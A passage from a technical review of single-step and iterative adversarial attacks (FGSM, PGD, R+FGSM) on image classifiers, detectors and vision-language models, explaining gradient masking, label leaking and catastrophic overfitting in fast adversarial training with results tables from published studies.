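Neither attack achieves much at the smallest budgets, and both fool almost every digit at the largest, so the difference shows up in between. At ε = 0.15, FGSM misses more than a quarter of the test digits that PGD turns into errors. A tester who tried only ε = 0.3 would miss this gap and conclude that one step is nearly as good as 20. Luck in the random start does not explain the gap, because Hummel and colleagues repeated PGD at ε = 0.15 from five random starts and accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%.

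The bottom row probably understates how often PGD can succeed. Its 20 steps add up to 0.2, too little to reach the edge of a box with ε = 0.3 from many starting points, so a longer run might have fooled the model on the remaining digits.

Both attacks look strong on MNIST because it allows such large budgets. At 8/255 (about 0.031), a common budget for colour photographs, neither attack would have brought this network's accuracy below about 94%. The well-known MNIST success rates of 90% and more depend on budgets eight to ten times as large.

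The same problem arises with photographs. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that FGSM cut the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50, a standard residual network, from 81.48% to 17.09%, while ten steps of PGD cut it to 2.00%. The paper calls the perturbations small, but its budget was 0.1, or about 26/255. FGSM would probably reduce accuracy less at 8/255, although the ImageNet figures suggest that the difference could be modest on some networks.

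### Vision transformers and recent residual networks

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another, now rival convolutional networks as image classifiers. They are also vulnerable to a single step. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, ran FGSM on two undefended CIFAR-10 models with these results:

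| Model | Unmodified images | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 97.28% | 22.58% | 15.98% | 13.24% | 12.67% |
| ResNet-56 | 94.37% | 50.72% | 41.54% | 32.6% | 20.9% |

The vision transformer was more accurate than the ResNet-56 on ordinary images but much less accurate under attack at 8/255. This difference shouldn't be attributed to the architecture alone, because FGSM changed 150,528 values (224 × 224 × 3) in each of the transformer's images and about 3,072 in each of the ResNet's. The transformer must have received enlarged images, and the attacker could change every copied pixel separately. By the √n rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the extra inputs alone could make the model more vulnerable.

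Each doubling of the budget reduced both models' accuracy by less than the first 8/255 had. The transformer's accuracy levelled off near 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. By contrast, the accuracy of a ten-class logistic regression model on MNIST under FGSM fell from 85.56% at ε = 0.01 to 16.62% at 0.05 and 0.44% at 0.1. This model's class scores are exact linear functions of the image, so larger steps kept reducing its accuracy until it misclassified almost every digit.

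The paper also reports PGD results, but they cannot be compared with its FGSM results because Korotkova and Katrutsa limited the two attacks differently. At ε = 8/255, FGSM could change every value in the image by the full 8/255, whereas PGD's changes could add up to only 8/255 across the whole image. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that is a change of about 0.0000002 per value. The vision transformer's accuracy of 97.28% after ten PGD steps is therefore not evidence that PGD is useless.

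#### Undefended models that survive one step

After a single step at 8/255, the ResNet-56 still classified half of the test images correctly. The two residual networks that Mądry and colleagues attacked at the same budget on the same dataset classified 27.5% and 32.7% correctly. All three had standard training, so ordinary differences between networks can change the result of an FGSM test by more than 20 percentage points.

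*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) found a similar spread in three sizes of DeiT, a well-known vision transformer. The researchers trained them without a defence on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

| DeiT size | Unmodified images | FGSM, ε = 8/255 | PGD, five steps, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 64.4% | 18.8% | 0.1% |
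| Small | 80.9% | 40.7% | 0.8% |
| Base | 81.5% | 45.4% | 1.6% |

One step fooled the tiny model on about 71% of the images it had classified correctly, but fooled the base model on only about 44%. The PGD column exaggerates the benefit of iterating because PGD had a budget more than three times as large. It still shows that five steps with a budget of about 26/255 are enough to break all three models.

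A larger model could resist one step because its loss is less steep or because its slopes change more inside the box. Only the first would also hinder PGD, so an iterative attack at 8/255 would help distinguish the two explanations. PGD at the same perturbation size removed almost all the accuracy that the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept under FGSM, which suggests that its slopes change. The undefended network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested at 4/255 showed the same pattern.

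A network's size doesn't reliably predict how well it resists a single step when trained without a defence. Mądry and colleagues found that extra capacity alone made undefended networks more robust to a single step, especially when the perturbation was small. Kurakin and colleagues varied the width of Inception v3 from half to twice the normal size and found that undefended networks were most robust at an intermediate width. They suggested that robustness improves with size until a network is large enough to overfit.

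### Vision-language models

A vision-language model generates an answer from an image and a text prompt. An attacker can use the gradient of the model's loss to alter the image without changing the prompt. Recent robustness tests of these models rely on iterative attacks, so they don't measure how often a single step would succeed.

The iterative results conflict. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on two open models using 500 questions about photographs. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 42.8% to 33.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision. These drops are much smaller than those of undefended classifiers, which fail almost completely under PGD. By contrast, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, with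 its original image encoder, was completely vulnerable to 100 iterations of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

A weak attack is a more likely explanation than real robustness. Fox and colleagues used between 5 and 30 steps, depending on the budget. Even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the photograph with any image, LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. A language model can guess some answers without seeing the picture. The scoring was also generous, since it accepted an answer that contained a human answer or formed part of one. A classifier that has to name the object in a picture has neither advantage.

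The Llama 3.2 Vision figures need particular caution. The model's accuracy on unmodified images was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to details of their set-up, such as prompt formatting. Accuracy under attack rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 36.2% at 16/255, but this difference is within the margin of error for 500 questions.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also tests LLaVA with APGD and an ensemble of APGD attacks on both image captioning and question answering. Using several tasks matters because a changed caption and a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question are different kinds of failure. An FGSM success rate would depend just as much on the task and the scoring.

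### Driving perception

An object detector has to find every object in a scene as well as name it. Two measures describe its performance: precision, the share of its detections that are right, and recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked a small version of the detector YOLOv8 that processed video from a Duckiebot, a miniature robot car. PGD took ten steps of 0.01. At ε = 0.04, they measured:

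| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified frames | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD | 0.22 | 0.15 |

One step reduced the detector's recall by about a third, while ten steps reduced it by more than three-quarters. FGSM mostly lowered the detector's confidence, so it missed vehicles or treated objects as background, but most of the remaining boxes stayed in the right place. PGD produced false detections at smaller budgets and often made the detector label stop signs and traffic lights as vehicles.

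The detector's loss combines errors in box position and class for all the objects in the frame. FGSM uses a single direction for all of these errors, which may be one reason it left so many detections intact. PGD can suppress some objects in its first steps and the remaining ones in later steps. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

The set-up limits how far these results apply to real cars. Al Islam and El-Wakeel had only 2,414 labelled frames from a model track and used 70% of them for training. The detector missed about a third of the objects even before any attack. The attacker had full access to the detector and altered the frames on the server that processed them, so the changes did not have to work through a camera, in bad weather or from a different viewpoint. Al Islam and El-Wakeel also equate ε = 0.04 with 8/255, but it is slightly more than 10/255.

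### Radio fingerprinting

One step comes closer to matching PGD in radio fingerprinting, which identifies a wireless device by the slight distortions its hardware adds to a signal. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of network to recognise ten devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. They measured the budget as the perturbation's power relative to the signal's.

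With a perturbation at −54 decibels, about four millionths of the signal's power, a convolutional network misidentified 87.2% of transmissions under FGSM and 96.2% under PGD. Random noise of the same power had hardly any effect. FGSM's success rate was therefore about nine-tenths of PGD's, compared with about two-thirds to three-quarters on the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues.

The small budget may partly explain this, because a straight-line approximation is most accurate close to the original input. The network's loss also seems steep, since such a faint change could hardly fool it otherwise. At −40 decibels, a stronger perturbation, both attacks fooled two recurrent networks, which process the signal as a sequence, almost 100% of the time. As with MNIST at ε = 0.3, PGD had almost no room to do better.

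The test conditions favoured the attacker. Ma and colleagues recorded the signals in an office, with each transmitter stationary, two metres from the receiver and in clear view of it. They then added the perturbation directly to the processed signal at the classifier's input. An attacker transmitting over the air would have to calculate a new perturbation for each packet and make it arrive at the right moment, so the researchers consider both FGSM and PGD impractical there. For their more realistic tests, they switched to a universal perturbation, a single pattern calculated in advance that works on many packets.

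## Why do models trained on single-step examples only look robust?

A network trained on single-step examples usually resists single-step attacks, but iterative attacks with the same perturbation limit can still fool it almost every time. The network's weights determine both its answers and the gradient the attack follows, so training can lower the loss on attacked images either by correcting the answers or by making the gradient misleading.

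### High scores against one step

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of unmodified ImageNet photographs and photographs moved one step towards the least likely class. Its accuracy compares with that of an undefended network as follows:

| Test images | Standard training | Single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class, ε = 8 | 27.2% | 74.5% |
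| One step towards the least likely class, ε = 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class, ε = 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The defended network scored between 73.5% and 74.5% against a single step at every budget from 2 to 16. It scored only 0.8 points higher than the undefended network against 20 steps towards the least likely class, and slightly lower than it against the basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues reported this weakness but still expected some protection against black-box attackers, because iterative examples seldom transferred between their networks.

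The contrast is even sharper on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. After Mądry and colleagues trained their wide residual network on FGSM examples, it classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The simple network, trained the same way, scored 90.9% and 0.0%. Both networks had kept a little accuracy under PGD after standard training, and FGSM training removed it. Training the wide network on PGD examples instead gave 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD. A tester who used only FGSM would have ranked the FGSM-trained wide network 39 points above the PGD-trained one, even though the PGD-trained one was more robust.

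The wide FGSM-trained network also classified attacked images more accurately (95.1%) than unmodified ones (90.3%), so the attack must somehow have made the images easier to classify.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet when they used plain FGSM for both training and testing. The network's accuracy was 76.6% on unmodified images and 88.7% on images attacked at ε = 8. In a validation set of 50,000 images, the attack must have corrected at least 6,000 of the network's misclassifications.

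A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the correct class from the perturbation, an effect called label leaking. The formula for FGSM includes the correct label y, so the pattern of pluses and minuses that it adds to the image depends on y. Because a single step is simple and predictable, the network can learn to recognise this pattern. The pattern is large enough to encode the class, since a CIFAR-10 image receives 3,072 signs and four would be enough to specify one of ten classes.

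"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" defines a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. The paper reports 79 leaked labels among 10,000 digits at ε = 0.3 for the earlier adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues. The leak had gone unnoticed because the attack caused many more errors than that, so accuracy still fell overall.

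The remedy is to compute the step from the model's predicted class or a target class instead of the true label. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, accuracy was 77.3% on unmodified images and 73.4% at ε = 8, so the attack no longer raised accuracy. The leak also disappeared under iterative attacks, probably because their output is more varied.

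The choice of label also matters for training. On ImageNet, training on FGSM steps computed from the predicted class raised accuracy under ordinary FGSM at ε = 8 only slightly, from 37.9% without adversarial training to 40.9%, while training on steps towards the least likely class raised it to 76.2%.

#### Testing whether the network reads the pattern

He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the idea directly in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, without a random start, until its robustness to PGD collapsed. They then computed each image's FGSM step from a random label. This step should push the image away from the random class, so an ordinary network would predict that class less than 10% of the time. The network trained at ε = 16/255 predicted it more than 90% of the time. At 8/255 the figure peaked at about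 40%, which suggests that the weaker pattern often failed to override the image's content.

Much of this ability depended on a single channel in the network's first layer. The 8/255 network classified 99.3% of FGSM examples correctly, but only 0.1% of PGD examples. When He and colleagues removed the one channel out of 64 whose output varied most, accuracy under FGSM fell to 13.0%, while accuracy on unmodified images changed by 0.4 points. Doing the same to a network that had not collapsed lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points.

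*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also locates the problem in the early layers, which change sooner and more than later layers. It calls the result "pseudo-robust shortcuts" and finds that removing them restores part of the lost robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a model learns to respond to a hidden trigger in its input.

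The network can recognise the pattern only if it is strong enough. When He and colleagues gradually lengthened the step along an image's FGSM direction, the probability of the correct class first fell, then recovered as the step approached the budget used in training. A shorter step could therefore fool the network when the full step could not. Kurakin and colleagues had found a related problem on ImageNet, where training with a fixed ε made the network robust only at that value, so they drew a new ε at random for each training image.

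#### Leaking without true labels in training

A network can also score higher under FGSM than on unmodified images when the attacks used in its training never used the true label. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 using single steps towards the least likely class. It classified 92.3% of unmodified images correctly and 95.2% after an FGSM step at ε = 16. An iterative attack at ε = 4 reduced its accuracy to 9.2%.

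Na and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. In a smaller network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at each unmodified image with the gradient at its FGSM version. For steps of about 1 to 3 on the 0–255 scale, the two gradients were, on average, slightly negatively correlated. When this happens, moving further in the original direction tends to lower the loss, so a longer step can correct an error. FGSM and least-likely-class images also had similar gradients, which would explain why training on one affects the other.

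This evidence is weaker than the random-label test, because the correlation was only just below zero and was an average over 128 images. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that recognises the full-strength pattern must have a loss that falls again somewhere along the step.

Label leaking cannot explain the 1.5% accuracy on ImageNet, because Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested that network on least-likely-class steps, which do not use the true label. The network still scored high on these single-step examples.

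### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general explanation. Write L_step for the loss after the single step and L_max for the highest loss anywhere in the box. The trainer wants a low L_max but minimises L_step, and a sufficiently flexible network can make L_step small in two ways:

- The network becomes robust: L_step ≈ L_max ≈ 0
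- The attack becomes bad: L_step ≪ L_max

Tramèr and colleagues call the bad-attack solution a degenerate minimum. It satisfies the training objective just as well as real robustness does, but the box still contains images with a high loss. They compare it to reward hacking, where a learning system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

An invented example with one pixel and a budget of 8 shows how this can happen. The table gives the loss of two models after different changes to the pixel:

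| Change to the pixel | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Degenerate model | 5.000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

For both models, the loss has a positive slope at the original image, so FGSM moves the pixel to +8. The loss there is 0.015 for the robust model and 0.010 for the degenerate one, so training slightly favors the degenerate model. But at −8 the degenerate model's loss is 5, which means it gives the correct class a probability of less than 1%. FGSM misses this because a small bump in the loss around the original image is enough to make it move the pixel in the wrong direction.

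The training losses that Mądry and colleagues recorded fit this account. The wide network trained on FGSM examples had an average loss of 0.0056 on those examples, close to the 0.0037 that standard training reached on unmodified images. Training had succeeded by that measure, but the network had no robustness to PGD.

PGD training makes the degenerate solution harder to reach because the attack can correct its direction after each step, but it does not rule that solution out. At ε = 16/255, He and colleagues also saw robustness fall to nearly zero in multi-step training when each step was 12/255 or longer, even with more steps.

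### Measuring misleading gradients

Gradient masking is the condition in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples remain. Tramèr and colleagues looked for it in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues by comparing the single step with an iterative attack on 1,000 test images:

| Measurement | Undefended Inception v3 | Trained on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss | 19% | 7% |
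| Cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The paper's figures of 19% for the undefended network and 7% for the defended one make sense only as the single-step attack's loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss. The paper describes the single step as getting "within" those percentages of the highest loss, but that would mean the attack works better against the defended network, and the paper argues that it works worse.

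The cosine similarity shows that the single step had become almost perpendicular to the change the iterative attack found. The defended network also had longer gradients than the undefended one, so training had not simply flattened the loss around each image. The loss was steeper at the image, but its slope there was a poor guide to the loss further away.

Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the images. Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular changes, all partly aligned with the gradient, would fool the defended network. At budgets of 10 or more on the 0–255 scale, they found none for about 80% of the 500 images they tested and more than 90 for most of the rest. An attacker who followed the gradient would therefore judge most of the images safe, although the iterative attack fooled this network on nearly all of them at ε = 16.

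The same researchers found gradient masking in small MNIST networks trained with FGSM at ε = 0.3, even though they computed the training steps from the predicted class instead of the true label to avoid label leaking. The loss from a single-step attack, as a share of the loss from an iterative attack, fell from 17% to 0% in one network design and from 25% to 0% in another.

The attack kept more of its strength against two designs. The share fell from 49% to 16% for a fully connected network that stayed close to linear, and from 25% to 8% for a convolutional network that randomly dropped input pixels during training. Without the random dropping, the convolutional network's share fell to 1%, probably because the network saw less varied attacks in training.

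### When another model's gradients work better

Tramèr and colleagues found that a defended Inception v3 was more vulnerable to gradients borrowed from another model than to its own. It misclassified 22.0% of unmodified images. At ε = 16/256, steps computed from its own gradient raised the error rate to 26.6%, while steps computed on an undefended Inception v4 raised it to 36.3%. If the defended model's own gradients were informative, they should have produced the stronger attack.

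As expected, the undefended Inception v3 made more errors on attacks from its own gradient (69.6%) than on attacks from Inception v4's (43.8%). A second defended network, Inception ResNet v2, showed the same reversal as the first, with 21.4% errors from its own gradient and 31.0% from Inception v4's. On MNIST, one defended network misclassified 3.7% of digits under its own FGSM attack and 29.3% under steps computed on a network with a different design. The exception was the network that dropped input pixels, whose own gradient still produced the strongest single-step attack.

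The reversal proves that the white-box single-step attack missed errors within the perturbation budget, but not how many. The iterative attack on the defended Inception v3 found far more errors than the transferred single-step attacks did.

#### Weaker examples, even against other models

Tramèr and colleagues found that training a network on single-step examples weakens the attacks computed on it. Single-step attacks computed on the undefended Inception v3 made Inception v4 misclassify 39.2% of images, but those computed on the defended version made it misclassify only 31.1%. If the training had only taught the network to resist these attacks, they should have fooled Inception v4 as often as before.

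This fits the degenerate minimum, but it has another possible explanation. Defended and undefended networks may simply have different weaknesses, in which case even a strong attack on one would transfer poorly to the other. The experiments of Na and colleagues on CIFAR-10 help to separate the two. They trained 20-layer networks with and without single-step examples, made attacks on one pair and tried them on a second pair with different starting weights. The table gives the accuracy that remained at ε = 16, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

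| Target | FGSM from undefended | FGSM from defended | Iterative from undefended | Iterative from defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| Defended | 66.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.5% |

The undefended target seems to have different weaknesses from the defended network. Iterative examples made on the defended network left the target's accuracy at 60.1%, although the same method worked very well when the source network was undefended.

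When the target was a defended network, iterative examples made on another defended network were the strongest attack, so the two networks shared many weaknesses. FGSM examples from the same source were the weakest attack. The source network had errors that transferred well, but a single gradient from it did not lead to them.

### How the gradients change during training

Models trained on single-step examples develop this false robustness during training. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. After 4,000 iterations, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts at ε = 8/255, but after 60,000, PGD raised it far more. The network's outputs on the two kinds of attack began to diverge after about 8,000 iterations, which suggests that masking developed early in the run.

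They also propose a simple warning sign of masking: the average loss does not rise steadily as the FGSM step gets longer. The loss rose steadily in a PGD-trained network but not in the FGSM-trained one. The check takes little compute because the attacker can reuse one gradient for every step length. However, the sign does not prove masking, since a longer step towards the least likely class also raised the accuracy of an undefended network on ImageNet.

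Masking can appear very suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches around the collapse, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Between two consecutive saves, the measurements changed as follows:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unmodified images | 73% | 80% |
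| Accuracy under ten steps of PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on unmodified images improved as robustness disappeared, which would have looked like progress to someone watching only that figure. Accuracy under a short iterative attack was also misleading, because it rose to 86% under three PGD steps of 2/255 while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. At a finer scale, Pan found that the cosine similarity began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the robustness did.

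#### Two solutions with almost the same training loss

Pan also tested whether the training loss differed between robust and collapsed weights. During the run he kept a moving average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. He then evaluated points on the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack at each one. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD dropped by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

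This is close to a direct observation of the two solutions that Tramèr and colleagues described. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. Pan concludes that the weights drift there because the movement barely raises the training loss.

Some of the robustness is real before the collapse. In the benchmark results that Pan reports, FGSM-trained networks kept 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when using the saved weights that did best against ten-step PGD. Networks trained on PGD examples kept 44.3%. Whether FGSM training fails in the usual way therefore depends partly on when it stops, and choosing when to stop requires testing with an iterative attack.

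Mądry and colleagues consider FGSM examples reasonable to train on when the perturbation budget ε is small, because the loss is then often nearly linear across the box of allowed perturbations.

### Taking the attack out of the network's control

If the problem arises because a model's weights shape the attacks it trains on, using attacks made on other models should reduce it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the single-step examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. When Inception v3 was trained with three such networks, the single-step attack was back to 18% of the iterative attack's loss, close to the 19% for the undefended network.

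The network then looked worse in a single-step test, where its error rate on examples made with its own gradients rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. Part of that rise came from training on fewer such examples. But the highest error rate from a set of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. White-box iterative attacks still caused about as many errors as before, so better gradients did not make the network robust to them.

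Na and colleagues went further by adding iterative examples made on a network that had already had single-step training. They call this cascade training, and they also tested a penalty for responding differently to the clean and attacked versions of an image. Their 110-layer CIFAR-10 networks had these accuracies:

| Training examples | FGSM, ε = 16 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps on the network itself | 95.2% | 9.2% |
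| Also single steps on other networks | 72.9% | 21.1% |
| Also iterative examples from a defended network | 66.7% | 33.4% |
| The same iterative examples, with the penalty | 69.1% | 42.5% |

The network with the highest FGSM score was the easiest to fool with an iterative attack, even though that attack had only a quarter of the budget. Every change that improved accuracy under the iterative attack also lowered the network's FGSM score well below the original 95.2%.

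## What changes when a random start is added to the single step?

With a random start, an attacker can run the single step many times on the same image and get a different result each time. Even one run is often stronger than plain FGSM. Training with random-start single steps can produce networks that resist iterative attacks, but only up to a certain perturbation budget, and researchers disagree about why the random start helps.

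### Why plain FGSM gains nothing from restarts

The output of plain FGSM depends only on the model, the image and the label. Unless the model's own calculations are random, a second run computes the same gradient and produces the same altered image, so repeated runs fool the model on the same images as a single run.

A random start makes restarts useful, as it does for PGD. If each run has a 25% chance of fooling the model on a particular image, four runs succeed at least once 68% of the time and ten runs 94% of the time.

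### R+FGSM

Single-step training can leave a network with gradients that mislead attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues traced to sharp curvature close to each image. Their attack R+FGSM therefore moves away from the image before it computes the gradient:

x′ = x + α · r, where each entry of r is +1 or −1 at random

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

The first move needs no gradient. The two step sizes add up to ε, so the result always stays in the box.

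The earlier two-input loss, L(a, b) = 0.5a + 0.1b − ab with ε = 1, shows the effect. Plain FGSM ended at a loss of −0.4. With α = 0.4 there are four possible starts, each followed by a gradient step of 0.6:

| Random start | Slope for a | Slope for b | End point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.4, +0.4) | +0.1 | −0.3 | (1.0, −0.2) | 0.68 |
| (+0.4, −0.4) | +0.9 | −0.3 | (1.0, −1.0) | 1.40 |
| (−0.4, +0.4) | +0.1 | +0.5 | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.00 |
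| (−0.4, −0.4) | +0.9 | +0.5 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.08 |

All four starts reach a higher loss than plain FGSM, and one reaches the highest loss in the box. The slope for b changes sign at a = 0.1. The two best starts have a = 0.4, which is past that point, so their gradients give the right direction for b.

If the loss is linear, the random move wastes part of the budget, because it adds nothing on average and leaves the gradient step a gain of only (ε − α)‖g‖₁ instead of ε‖g‖₁. With α = ε/2, the expected gain is half of FGSM's, because every pixel that first moved the wrong way returns to its original value. Restarts hardly help, since the random signs would have to be right for nearly all the pixels at once to match FGSM. So if R+FGSM regularly beats FGSM on a network, the loss must be nonlinear inside the box.

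It did so on all five ImageNet networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested. They used the versions of these attacks that step towards the least likely class, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2, on 10,000 images. The table gives error rates:

| Network | One step | Random start, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v4, standard training | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
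| Inception ResNet v2, standard training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random start added between 6 and 10 points on the undefended networks and 38 points on the defended Inception v3.

A random move followed by one gradient step also did better than two gradient steps on the defended Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this model's gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On the defended Inception ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps did better than a random move and one gradient step.

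### Training with a random start

R+FGSM was much less useful for training. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples until it classified more than 90% of them correctly, but it classified only 18.0% of examples correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, got much better results with a different random start and a longer gradient step. Their version draws the start η uniformly from the whole box, takes a step of size α and clips the total change to the budget:

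δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε )

"Fast Is Better Than Free" compares R+FGSM with a new recipe that uses a uniform random start and a longer step, training ten networks with each on MNIST at ε = 0.3. R+FGSM gave an average accuracy under PGD of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed. The new recipe gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Most of the improvement came from the uniform start, which alone raised the average to 72.9%. The longer step alone did not help.

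On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Wong and colleagues tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack | Unmodified images | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
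| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

A shorter run reached 45% in six minutes. On ImageNet, with a budget of only 2/255, training took 12 hours on four graphics cards and gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD.

The method scores 4.6 points below PGD training in Wong and colleagues' own table, although they call it as effective. It matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published for PGD training, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test.

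PGD might also have missed errors in these networks, as FGSM had in earlier ones, so the researchers formally verified two small MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1, the proven worst-case accuracy was 96.8% after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. The robustness was real, at least for small networks and a budget well below the 0.3 used in training. Verification at 0.3 required too much computation to finish.

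### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the CIFAR-10 table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of passes through the training data, a fairly robust network falls to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on its training images, while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. Leaving out the random start or taking too large a step can cause the collapse, and some learning-rate schedules and training lengths make it more likely.

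After each epoch, the researchers ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images to check for a drop in accuracy. When they stopped training as soon as accuracy dropped, networks trained with plain FGSM kept 38.9% accuracy under PGD, and those trained with the step of 16/255 kept 40.4%. These partly trained networks classified only about 71% of unmodified images correctly.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples were too uniform. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, and R+FGSM with α = ε/2 changes nearly every pixel by +ε, −ε or zero, so a network can learn to resist only those values. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the damaging changes tended to be between zero and ε in size. A uniform random start adds these intermediate values to the training examples.

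Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by removing the same variety from PGD training. After ten steps of PGD, they pushed every pixel's change out to +ε or −ε. Networks trained on these examples at ε = 8/255 scored 50.6% against a strong PGD attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Intermediate values were therefore unnecessary when the signs were well chosen.

### A random start shrinks the change

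Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start helps mainly by making the training changes smaller. Consider a single pixel with a positive slope and the recommended step of 1.25ε. The random start is uniform between −ε and ε, so after the step the change is uniform between 0.25ε and 2.25ε. Clipping then reduces everything above ε to ε:

- With probability 0.625, the change ends at exactly ε, which contributes 0.625ε² to the mean square.
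- Otherwise it lies between 0.25ε and ε, which contributes (1/2ε) ∫ x² dx over that range, or about 0.164ε².

The mean squared change is therefore 0.789ε², compared with ε² for plain FGSM. A negative slope gives the same result. The general formula, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion derive in their appendix, is

mean squared change per pixel = −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3

The calculation assumes that a pixel's random start does not affect the sign of its own slope. The square root of 0.789 is 0.888, so at ε = 8/255 the typical change is about 7.1/255. The bound on the error of a straight-line approximation grows with the squared length of the change, so the bound falls by 21%.

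If the shorter length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks this way, stopped training before any collapse and tested the networks at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD was 45.4% with the shorter step, 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% with plain FGSM at the full step. At this budget, a slightly shorter step could replace the random start.

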